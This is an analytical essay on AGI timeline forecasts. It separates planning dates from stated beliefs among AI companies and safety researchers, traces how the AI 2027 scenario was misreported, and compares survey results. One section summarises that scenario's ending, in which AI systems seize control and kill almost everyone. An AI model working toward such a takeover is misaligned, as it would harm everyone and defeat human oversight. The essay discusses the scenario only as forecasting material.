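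He went further than hedging and advised people to skip intermediate steps, such as by applying directly to an AI company instead of first spending a year somewhere irrelevant to gain credentials. He thought the only things that mattered were those that had to happen before AGI arrived, because AGI could do the rest. He accepted that some people would bet on later dates, but considered these bets less valuable than they would be if AGI were 20 years away. Like the inventor of nearcasting, he found a near date easier to plan for, since most of the companies, officials and technologies that would matter already existed.

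His median has since moved later. When asked in the comments whether it was still 2027, he said it was closer to 2030, and in February 2026 he added a note giving the end of 2029. He explained that his numerical predictions for 2025 had been slightly too high and that the progress had changed the world less than he expected. Some of this shift would have happened anyway as months passed without AGI. But if working under a 2027 assumption had pulled his credence toward that date, his median should have stayed near 2027. Motivated reasoning should also have made him slow to accept evidence against the early date, yet he accepted it publicly in the same post that had told others to hurry. This is one person's record over about 14 months, and he might have moved even further without those influences.

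In early 2025 the head of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, asked what AI companies should do if AI could replace a top researcher at one of them by 2027. He called this "plausible" and wrote further down that these were his median timelines, which means he gave it about an even chance. A reader who stopped at "plausible" could easily have thought he considered it unlikely, because the word on its own suggests a modest probability, perhaps the 10% or 20% at which a sensible person starts to worry. People usually worry about the opposite mistake, in which readers overestimate how strongly someone believes in an early date.

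He separated his belief from the case for planning. He argued that people with later medians should still give his scenario more than a 10% chance, and that this was reason enough for somebody to have a plan for it. Under the cost-ratio rule, this follows only if being late is much worse than being early. He didn't calculate a ratio, but someone who shared his fear of being unprepared could agree that a plan was needed without accepting his median.

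### Anthropic's "could" and "expect"

Anthropic has published more dates for the arrival of "powerful AI" than most AI companies have for similar milestones, and the wording varies. Anthropic (2025) defined the term in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in all the ways a person working remotely can, and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. It could also control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. This milestone is at least as demanding as the usual definitions of AGI.

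In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* reported both the date and the caveat. Amodei was more definite in January 2025, when, according to Ord's essay for Forethought, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". In a statement published after the Paris AI summit that February, Anthropic was less confident about 2027, which it described only as possible, but almost certain about 2030.

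In its March 6 submission to the White House, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is close to what Amodei wrote in his essay. But in a web post about the submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The company credited this to *Machines of Loving Grace*, although Amodei had written only that it could happen. It had also moved the end of the range from some time in 2027 to early that year.

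*What AI companies want from Trump*, published in the newsletter Transformer, accurately quoted the stronger sentence. Its readers might have concluded, correctly, that Anthropic thought powerful AI probable by early 2027. Anthropic itself had turned the possibility into an expectation before any journalist was involved.

A LessWrong commenter noticed the difference and took it as a sign that Anthropic's real claim was much weaker than the web post suggested. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, Anthropic could make the same argument by pointing to the word "could". But on the first page of the submission, Anthropic also wrote without qualification that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration". The administration's term ends in January 2029.

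Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined these wordings in November 2025 and guessed that the sentence about the administration implied a probability of perhaps 80% by January 2029. The probability by mid-2027 could then be fairly high or as low as 25%. For the sake of argument, the post assumed that Anthropic meant about 50% by early 2027. Forecasts made at 50% should fail about half the time, so a failure wouldn't discredit the company much if it admitted the mistake and revised its views. The post noted that Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, had confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. The author knew of nobody else there with timelines as short as Clark's and Amodei's, though he thought many employees expected AGI only somewhat later. "Anthropic expects" may therefore describe the views of its leaders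 better than those of its staff.

Anthropic wanted the government to help build 50 gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, tighten controls on chip exports to China, and use AI wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video. Each request looks more urgent if powerful AI is close, and Anthropic sells AI, so a reader might suspect that the company's belief is motivated by its interests. If the date were mainly a sales pitch, though, one would expect the strongest version in the document addressed to officials, and that document had the weaker sentence about 2027. It also had the unhedged claim about the administration, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic also asked for government testing of AI models, including its own, which would be an odd request from a company exaggerating only for profit.

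### What Amodei said when asked for numbers

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei again used "could", writing that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further out. He then posed a thought experiment in which a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears around 2027, and asked readers to imagine its effects.

Two news outlets made Amodei's statements sound firmer than they were. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed his concerns to a "strong belief" about what would happen within a year or two. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article, *Country of geniuses in a data center* (2026), was that every AI cluster "will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". Amodei had written "suppose" and "imagine". Axios had some excuse, because Amodei had called 2026 or 2027 most likely only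 a year before, and a journalist who knew that might reasonably read his new "could" in that light. The Fortune headline is harder to excuse because it replaced a supposition with a prediction.

A few weeks later, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he thought AGI was one year away and not ten. Amodei put the probability of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He thought it was hard to go much higher because an invasion of Taiwan or turmoil at several companies could delay it. He also had slight doubts about tasks where success is hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He expected AI to be able to do software engineering from start to finish in one or two years.

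These numbers don't fit easily with his statement in February 2025 that arrival by 2030 was almost certain. If the probability of a country of geniuses by early 2036 is 90%, the probability by 2030 can't be higher, and should be lower unless there is no chance of arrival between those dates. He may have become less confident, or may have meant less by "almost certainly" than most people would. Even so, 90% within ten years is much more than a planning assumption. By his account, his estimate was already about 50% in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so his confidence can't have begun with the company's need for investors, though it may have grown with that need.

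Patel also asked why a company that thinks AGI is imminent doesn't buy more computing power. The cost-ratio rule suggests one possible answer. If a company borrows to buy chips for AGI in 2027 and AGI comes in 2030, it may go bankrupt, whereas if it buys too few it only loses customers. If being a year too early costs it four times as much as being a year too late, it should plan its purchases for the 80th percentile of its distribution, well after its median. An executive could sensibly ask the government to prepare for 2027 and, with the same forecast, order chips as if AGI were coming years later.

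Amodei complained to Patel that people had "repeatedly misunderstood" his predictions about programming. In early 2025 he had said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. The Redwood Research author thought in November that this hadn't come true, though he called the situation complicated. Amodei replied that it had come true at Anthropic and at many companies using its models. He added that people had thought he meant the world would need 90% fewer software engineers, which is a far larger change.

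He is right that these are different milestones, and a listener who confused them misread him. But his original sentence wasn't limited to Anthropic and its customers, so he was also defending a narrower claim than the one he had made. He did not say he had only been planning for the possibility, and none of the other people discussed here later excused a claim of belief that way either. The closest example would be Anthropic defending its 2027 date by pointing to the word "could", which it could do.

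### A target and a skeptic

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it wanted to have automated AI research by March 2028. Redwood Research quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company might be quite wrong about its dates, but that "this is currently how we plan and organize". This describes a planning date almost exactly. Pachocki gave no probability, and the Redwood author couldn't tell whether OpenAI was making a prediction or setting an ambitious goal. OpenAI still had the target in September 2026.

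A target differs from the planning dates discussed so far because the planner is trying to meet it. The safety researcher who prepares for 2028 would be delighted if AGI took until 2040, and her preparations don't bring it closer, whereas OpenAI's engineers are working to meet their date. Managers often set goals they expect to miss, since a demanding deadline can get more out of people than a realistic one. A company's target could therefore be earlier than its median forecast even if it had no fear of being late. Outsiders who read the target as a forecast would then think the company more confident than it is.

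The Redwood Research author put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He defined powerful AI as able, among other things, to do nearly all AI research without human help. He thought AI at least that capable was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. These estimates were enough for him to conclude that society was "massively underpreparing". Although his organization works on AI safety and presumably benefits from a sense of urgency, he spent thousands of words arguing that the best-known early date was wrong.

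His main reason was a trend measured by METR, a research group that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. The trend implied that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at tasks of about 16 hours, but Anthropic's date seemed to require AI that could do practically all research engineering by then. Progress has since been faster than he extrapolated. A model that METR evaluated in March 2026 had already reached at least 16 hours. METR can't measure reliably beyond that, so its results don't show how much closer AI has come to doing practically all research engineering. He proposed judging Anthropic's prediction by July 2027 at the latest.

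### How often early plans come without early beliefs

People in the field often say that safety organizations plan for early AGI without believing in it. To test this fairly, we should count speakers instead of statements, since Anthropic would otherwise dominate the count. Of the eight speakers, three state a credence, two state a planning assumption or target, and three state both separately. No speaker is unclear throughout, but several of Anthropic's sentences are, including its statement to the White House about what "could" happen by 2027.

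Three of the eight statements describe planning around a scenario the planners didn't consider probable, or didn't claim was probable. These are the Open Philanthropy essays, the argument for working on prosaic AGI, and nearcasting, all published between 2016 and 2022. The same man was responsible for two of them. Anthropic, the workshop leader, and the head of Apollo Research considered the early date they planned for about as likely as not, or likelier. Their statements date from late 2024 or early 2025. OpenAI gave no probability, and the Redwood author gave no planning date. So the common view fits the older statements much better than the newer ones.

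One explanation is that AI improved. Someone who prepared in 2016 for a 10% chance and followed the evidence might have reached 50% by 2025 without any bias. Drift would produce the same pattern if preparing for early dates had led the planners of 2016 to believe in them. But the later statements come mostly from different people, so the pattern can't show how any one planner's credence changed. It may also reflect who chooses to publish. In 2016 a writer had to explain to skeptical readers why a small probability mattered, but by 2025 a writer whose median date for AGI was early could find a large audience.

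The eight cases aren't a random sample, so they shouldn't be turned into a percentage for the whole field. They all come from people prominent enough for others to discuss their dates, and none comes from a government. People who quietly prepare for a date they consider unlikely leave no statement to classify. A foundation's staff might reject every six-year project because AGI could arrive in 2028, and never write down the assumption or its probability. A survey of safety organizations' employees would give a much better estimate if it asked separately what arrival date their work assumes and how likely they think AGI is to arrive by then.

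Nobody seems to have measured how often audiences mistake such statements for beliefs. The coverage of Amodei offers only a few examples, some of them accurate. A study could show readers the original statements, ask what probability each author gives to the date, and compare their answers with the authors' own numbers. The statement from Apollo Research's head would be useful to include because readers might guess too low a probability.

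| Speaker and date | AI milestone | Wording about the date | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky for Open Philanthropy, May 2016 | Transformative AI | "at least 10%" within 20 years | Both, kept apart |
| Alignment researcher, November 2016 | Roughly human-level AGI | "significant chance" in 10–20 years, if known methods can produce it | Both, kept apart |
| Inventor of nearcasting, 2022 | Transformative AI | Arrives in a world "relatively similar to today's" | Planning assumption |
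| Workshop leader, 2024 | AI that can do 95% of 2022's remote work | "My median expectation" is three years | Credence, also used as the planning date |
| Head of Apollo Research, 2025 | AI that can replace a top AI researcher | "Plausible" by 2027, and his median | Both, kept apart |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027; "could" in the submission | Credence, inconsistently worded |
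| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Automated AI research | March 2028 is "how we plan and organize" | Planning date and target |
| Redwood Research, November 2025 | Anthropic's "powerful AI" | "around 6% likely" by early 2027 | Credence |

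## How the AI 2027 scenario was read as a prediction

The best-known early date for AGI comes from a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which narrates the arrival of superhuman AI month by month. Early in 2027, AI systems learn to do practically all programming and then speed up the research that improves them. By December they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the story's two endings, the United States and China keep racing, and AI systems kill almost everybody in 2030. In the other, the leading American company slows down for a few months and people survive. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

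AI 2027 was a forecast, and its year was originally one author's median estimate for when AGI would arrive, not a date by which people should be ready. His median had changed by the time the scenario was published, but the year stayed the same.

### Where the year came from

When the team started its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, as it had been since December 2022, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He relied on this forecast in his own life, writing in February 2024 that he expected to need his money within three years because the chance of AGI would reach about 50% by then. This looks like a belief, since someone who merely plans for an early date has no reason to base decisions about their savings on it.

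The draft was ready in December 2024. Two months later Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Nikola Jurkovic and Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland about the gap between passing benchmark tests and doing real work. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided that this would take too much time and change none of its implications. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more readable, announced the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027*. His answer there to whether the team really expected things to move so fast was "Sort of no". He explained that the story still centered on 2027 because that was the year Kokotajlo considered most likely, and because changing it would be annoying.

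Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 at publication, and Alexander's was in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance of things going that fast or faster. 2027 could still have been close to the most likely year for everyone on the team, since the mode of such a forecast comes well before its median. One reader pointed out that forecasts on two public sites had the same shape at the time, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

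Another reader found it disingenuous to build the scenario around a mode. One of the authors replied that any year between roughly the 15th and the 85th percentile seemed fine to him if the team was open about it. He added that the scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, not a compromise among five people. The year 2027 fell within that percentile range, but it is harder to say whether the team was open enough. The authors noted in a footnote on the front page that their medians were somewhat later than 2027, and Kokotajlo mentioned his later median in interviews, including the first one, with the journalist Kevin Roose. But in its main text, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls the scenario its authors' "best guess" and states that "Our goal is predictive accuracy". The authors hoped that concrete predictions would let people work out years later who had been right. In a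 box further down, they described AI's progress over the course of 2027 as "roughly our median guess". They seem to have meant how fast AI would improve once it reached the level shown in the scenario, since they added that it could go up to five times slower or faster, but a reader who had missed the footnote could easily think they meant the year.

In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a paragraph to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. This explanation had previously been in a footnote, and by then the title was much better known than the footnote.

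The AI 2027 authors had taken more care over other kinds of uncertainty. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview released in August 2026, Lifland said that one of several reasons for writing two endings was a worry that a single ending would make the authors seem more confident than they were. He also explained why they couldn't just write down the most likely event at each step. A shocking event with a 3% chance of happening each month probably won't happen in any given month, so a story that always follows the most likely course will leave it out. But the event has about a two-thirds chance of happening at least once over three years, so a story without it would be too uneventful. The authors therefore included specific details they considered unlikely, such as the exact goals the AI systems develop, which Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. For the main points,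 including the timeline, they tried to write what they thought most likely. Readers who took the date more seriously than the details were therefore reading the story as its authors intended.

### Newspapers and the supposed delay

At the end of December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model with later dates, and in January several newspapers said that an expert had pushed back the predicted end of the world. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly reported that 2027 had been the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding, and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that his team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". But it contrasted 2027 with the new model's dates, the 2030s for automated coding and 2034 for superintelligence, as if the group had replaced one estimate with another of the same kind.

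The AI Futures Project published its correction that month. It objected to three kinds of error and named the outlets responsible for each.

| Outlet | Implied confidence in 2027 | Compared the old most likely year with the new model's output | Took Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Independent | No | Yes | Yes |
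| The Washington Post | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inc | Yes | No | No |

Only the first column is about mistaking a scenario for a confident prediction. The other two errors made the authors' change of mind look larger than it was. The group's website let visitors run the new model, and the dates they saw first were based on Lifland's estimates for the inputs, because he was the model's lead author. The group stated this in a note beside the graph. But Kokotajlo is more famous, and some reporters attributed Lifland's dates to him. Kokotajlo's own dates were already earlier than Lifland's, so this made him appear to have pushed his forecast back several years more than he had.

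The displayed date wasn't Lifland's median either, because it was the model's output with every uncertain input set to its median, which can be far from the median of the results. Suppose two obstacles in AI development remain, and each will take one, two or nine years to overcome, with equal probability. Setting each to its median of two years gives a total of four years, but only four of the nine equally likely combinations take four years or less, and the median total is ten.

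The newspapers' dates implied that superintelligence had been delayed by seven years, from 2027 to 2034. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's by about three and a half, from 2031 to the start of 2035. The comparison is rough because these medians are for AGI, not superintelligence, but it suggests that Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their forecasts by between a third and a half of the apparent delay. The Independent also mentioned a delay of about three years, which was close, but did not explain how that fit with the other dates.

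The headlines also treated a forecast of when AI will surpass people as a forecast of when people will die, a bigger mistake that the correction doesn't list separately. The two would be the same only if disaster were certain. Inc's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", which nobody had predicted. In the scenario, people die in 2030, in one of the two endings, and the authors weren't sure that AI systems which had seized control would kill everyone. Lifland puts the chance of that below 50% and recalls that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. The Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left", and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Kokotajlo as rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End", although the new model gave no date for that.

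Much of this coverage comes from one Guardian article. The Irish Examiner republished it as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which begins by correctly saying that Kokotajlo now expects autonomous coding to take longer than he first predicted. A Bulgarian version, Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, includes the authors' warning that 2027 was only a "most likely" guess and that some of them had later dates. A Romanian version, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, reports that they described the scenario as only one possibility. If the Guardian's text also included such a caveat, its readers got a fair account of the old forecast under a headline that implied much more confidence.

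Other details changed in the retelling. In the Bulgarian and Romanian versions, humanity dies by the middle of 2030, as in the story. TechCentral.ie gave the date as "the mid-2030s", about five years later. The Independent left the words "most likely year" out of a short summary of its own article, and wrote that the project had predicted AI "could" reach superintelligence by 2027. Readers may take that as a claim about what is probable, as the experiments on "can" suggest.

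The correction can't be used to estimate how often journalists misread the scenario, because its authors picked articles that contained errors, and outlets that copy one another shouldn't count as independent cases. Some reports were more careful. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* said the milestones had seemed "plausibly within reach by 2027" and that the authors had recognized the uncertainty. A fair estimate would need a random sample of articles, including the many from spring 2025, before anyone had postponed a forecast.

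The group accepted part of the blame, conceding that comparing the dates was "tricky" because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. People who weren't journalists had told the group they were confused too.

### Readers inside the field

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in mid-2025 by a longtime member of the LessWrong community, proposed that the community reconsider its focus on doom if the world still felt much the same in January 2028. He suspected that some of the fear came from old emotional wounds, a version of the charge of motivated belief in which the motive is emotional relief instead of money. He expected people to respond to an uneventful 2027 by saying that timelines were slightly longer than they had thought but AGI was still just around the corner. He compared this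 to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually repeats.

A commenter replied that the post had the forecasts wrong. Most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI was most likely between about 2032 and 2037, he said, so an uneventful 2027 would be no surprise on about 80% of the predictions people had put on record. The poster answered that he "honestly didn't know that", because almost everything he heard was about AGI in the next few years. He had been in the community since 2011, and if he could mistake an unusually early forecast for the typical one, a newspaper reader had little chance of avoiding the same error. The commenter recalled that even AI 2027 gave 2029 a higher probability than 2027, which conflicts with its authors' statement that 2027 was their most likely year when they published.

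Another commenter in the thread explained how such an impression could arise. AI 2027 had its own website with elaborate animations, a famous blogger among its authors and a video about it, while forecasts for the 2030s had nothing comparable. The commenter who had made the correction agreed that very early dates got too much coverage. He thought this was partly reasonable, because the possibility of AGI arriving soon is what calls for action now. But he expected many people to conclude that the field had confidently predicted early AGI, and he expected arguments about it later. Another participant doubted that strategy had much to do with the coverage. He argued that early dates spread because they are exciting, and that the resulting attention is unlikely to match what they deserve on strategic grounds. In his view, anyone who wants to give early arrival extra weight should first correct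 for the excitement.

The post then asked whether the scenario's writers had honestly thought the timeline was that short, or had wanted a date close enough to frighten people. One reader charitably suggested that the writers might have given transformative AI a 10% chance by 2027, far more than most people did, and wanted the public to think that case through. Kokotajlo rejected both suggestions. "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short," he replied, and he now gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

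A sympathetic reader had mistaken a belief for a planning assumption, which is easy to do for anyone who knows the argument for preparing early. The distinction matters to critics because if 2027 had been only a planning assumption, an uneventful 2027 would be almost no evidence about the authors' judgment. Since Kokotajlo had put roughly even odds on a date close to 2027, an uneventful year would count slightly against him.

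Other critics understood the forecast but objected to something else. One, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, knew that no author's median was 2027. The critic wrote that the work differed from other short stories because its authors presented it as a forecast based on rigorous modeling, with five research appendices and simulation code. The Independent reported that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticizes claims about AI, called the narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". A commenter thought the scenario described things going faster than its authors expected, and that public figures in AI should be more conservative. Someone replied that it could be just as prudent to warn people about a danger that might come much sooner than they think. Warning people is a good reason to publish an early scenario, but it wasn't why the authors chose the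 year.

Lifland told AXRP that the title had contributed to people focusing on the date, more than the team had expected. He thought many readers had correctly concluded that AGI could come quickly, while some fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. The team had chosen the title by surveying its members. One member, whose first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", later thought that of his three favorites, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like", the one without a year in it, would have been better than the actual title.

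The group labeled its next major work more clearly. Plan A, published in July 2026, describes the world year by year until 2040 on the assumption that the United States makes only good decisions about AI. "Plan A isn't another prediction. It's a wish list," Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Its forecasts are conditional on those decisions, with China and everyone else meant to respond as they plausibly would. The intelligence explosion follows soon after 2040 only "for narrative flow", and Alexander thinks it could wait until 2100 if making AI safe took that long. Axios correctly reported Plan A as a proposal to delay superintelligence rather than a forecast that it would come in 2040. But AXRP's introduction to its August interview with Lifland called the group's newest work "AI 2040". Listeners who know only that name and "AI 2027" could conclude that the group has postponed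 its prediction by 13 years.

Alexander's announcement also shows a temptation for scenario writers to count only their successes as predictions. He credits AI 2027 with having "predicted" the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. That is fair, because the authors were aiming for accuracy. But they then have to count the year in the title as a prediction too, with the probability they gave it, and can't call it an illustration if it turns out wrong.

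### How the authors' dates moved

The January 2026 correction includes a record of both men's median forecasts for when AGI would arrive, going back several years. Some of the early entries were reconstructed from answers to related questions.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024, drafting begins | 2027 | 2038 |
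| Around December 2024, draft finished | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The updates of April and August 2026 moved the medians earlier again, mostly in April. Kokotajlo's is now around the first half of 2029, close to where it was when the scenario came out. The newspapers had reported his longer timelines when his median was near its latest. Lifland's interview with AXRP was also out of date by the time it was released. In it, he gave Kokotajlo's median as about 2030 and warned that recent progress might already have shortened the group's timelines, which it had by the release.

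These figures are a small test for drift, because both men spent more than a year writing in detail about AGI in 2027. Kokotajlo began with that date and moved away from it before publication. Lifland moved toward it, from 2038 to 2031. He cites evidence for most of that change, such as early results from the timelines model and higher-than-expected AI scores on a test of research tasks. But his median fell by three years in the middle of 2024, and he writes that he has forgotten why and thinks it was at least partly "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". His colleagues may have had better arguments, in which case he was right to listen, but drift would look the same to him. In 2021 he had been on guard against it, assuming that people in AI safety lean toward early dates or enter the field because they already expect early AGI.

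After publication he moved his median back to 2035. He began moving it in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the timelines model. He told AXRP that two outside critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger known as titotal, had pointed out problems in the model, though he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. Writing the story may have pulled his median toward 2027, but any such effect didn't last after the errors were found.

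Motivated belief doesn't fit Kokotajlo's revisions well either. Between January 2025 and January 2026 his median moved about three and a half years later, far more than one uneventful year would require, while his reputation was closely tied to an early date. He also wrote that it was "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen again, since they hadn't from 2020 to 2024. In April 2026, with 2027 less than nine months away, he moved his median earlier again, which doesn't fit the idea that he had moved it later to avoid embarrassment when 2027 arrived. The two men share a model and a workplace, so their revisions aren't fully independent evidence.

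The group's assessment, which Kokotajlo gave in November 2025, is that AI has advanced somewhat more slowly than in the story. The effect on the dates depends on how much more slowly. The story reaches superintelligence 32 months after its publication. At two thirds of that pace, the same progress would take 48 months and end in April 2029, and at half the pace it would end in August 2030. Simple stretching may mislead, however, because the authors expected most of the acceleration to come in 2027. They considered their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than the rest, so progress in those years, which has been the easiest to grade, is the weakest evidence about the disputed part.

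How badly people misread AI 2027 depends on which claim they took from it. The claim that Kokotajlo expected AGI by 2027 had been accurate for about two years, but it was off by one year when the scenario appeared, because his median was then 2028. The claim that all five authors expected AGI by 2027 was wrong, by about four years in Lifland's case. The claim that the whole field expected it by then was even further off, if the commenter who gave 2032 to 2037 knew a typical group of people. Nobody on the team was confident of any particular year. Kokotajlo's median implies that he put the probability of AGI by the end of 2027 below 50%, though probably not far below. Readers who thought he was nearly certain were therefore about as wrong as those who thought he meant 10%.

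## What surveys, stated probabilities and bets show about belief

Kokotajlo and Lifland have spent years publishing their own estimates of when AGI will arrive, which few other people in AI safety have done. Learning what the rest of the field believes requires a survey that asks both safety researchers and outsiders for probabilities, without mentioning plans. If early dates were only planning assumptions mistaken for beliefs, safety researchers in such a survey would give about the same dates as outsiders.

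### Dates from different groups

Safety researchers give earlier dates for AGI. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Their median answer was 2033. Two months later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, put a similar question to its standing panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

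The real gap is wider, because panelists chose their years on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. On that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median expert thought arrival before 2100 was 80% likely. Multiplying by 80% lowers the three chances to 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the experts' median without the assumption in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

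Someone who shared the panel's distribution and thought being late was four times as bad as being early would plan for 2039. To plan for 2028, they would have to think being late was far more than four times as bad. So most people who organize their work around 2028 either fear being late much more than that or expect AGI much sooner than the typical expert does. The answers from the summit suggest that many of them expect it sooner.

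But a median of 2033 is also well after the dates the field is famous for. It is consistent with a LessWrong commenter's remark that most people he knew with short timelines expected AGI between about 2032 and 2037. Safety researchers do expect AGI earlier than others, but outsiders who think that they as a group expect it in 2027 are wrong.

| Group | Asked in | Milestone | Median year for a 50% chance |
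|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters (32–34 people) | 2022 | AI that passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | 2060 |
| Tournament experts (23–24 people) | 2022 | The same | 2046 |
| 2,778 published AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms most professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
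| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The first two rows come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 for 169 experts and superforecasters. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's timeline results with the institute, also reports forecasts of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and AI specialists at 9%, but only five specialists answered, so one person could have moved their median a lot.

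Part of the difference between groups comes from who joins them. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from the early 2010s in which people from conferences on AGI gave a median date of 2040, and people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave 2048. Their 10% dates were only a year apart, at 2022 and 2023. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to go to a conference about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

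Selection can make a field lean early even if none of its members has a motive or has drifted. Suppose a thousand people read the evidence honestly, and their median dates for AGI are spread evenly between 2030 and 2060. If only those with a median before 2040 take jobs in AI safety, the average median in the field will be 2035, while the average for all thousand is 2045. Everyone in the field can then truthfully say that they believed in early AGI before anybody paid them to, and the field can still be wrong. None of the four explanations of early dates covers this case well, because each person has read the evidence soundly but the group isn't a representative sample of the people who did.

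The surveys give less support to the idea that safety researchers expect what they want. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI professionals when people should build AGI. Most of the safety researchers, of whom there were about ten, answered "eventually, but not soon". If they expected what they wanted, they would expect AGI late. Any motive for predicting early dates would have to be something other than wanting AGI soon, such as status or a sense of purpose.

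A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post about a later study described such a motive. He wrote that if safety researchers are right, they may be the most important people in history, and that stories about doom and salvation have always given people a sense of meaning. Superforecasters, he argued, would lose little by raising their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. He acknowledged that superforecasters might have their own biases, but thought the two cases were far from symmetrical. He was comparing the groups' views on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The two sides in that study hardly differed on whether powerful AI would arrive this century.

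### What the dates refer to

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. But the groups nearly agreed on the chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which the worried group put at 88% and the skeptics at 90%.

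The two groups' forecasts diverged on when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group gave a median of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. Some skeptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of transformative AI, thinks the main disagreement is now about how soon AI would transform the world after AGI arrives. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay for Planned Obsolescence, she suspects that many people who aren't worried expect AGI early but the transformation very late. She suggests measuring the difference by physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields in 2028, then on the fastest view it would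 soon need only months or even days to invent things that would have taken people centuries. On what she calls a slow view, the world would still become unrecognizable within years. She thinks most skeptics expect research to go modestly faster, or merely not to slow down.

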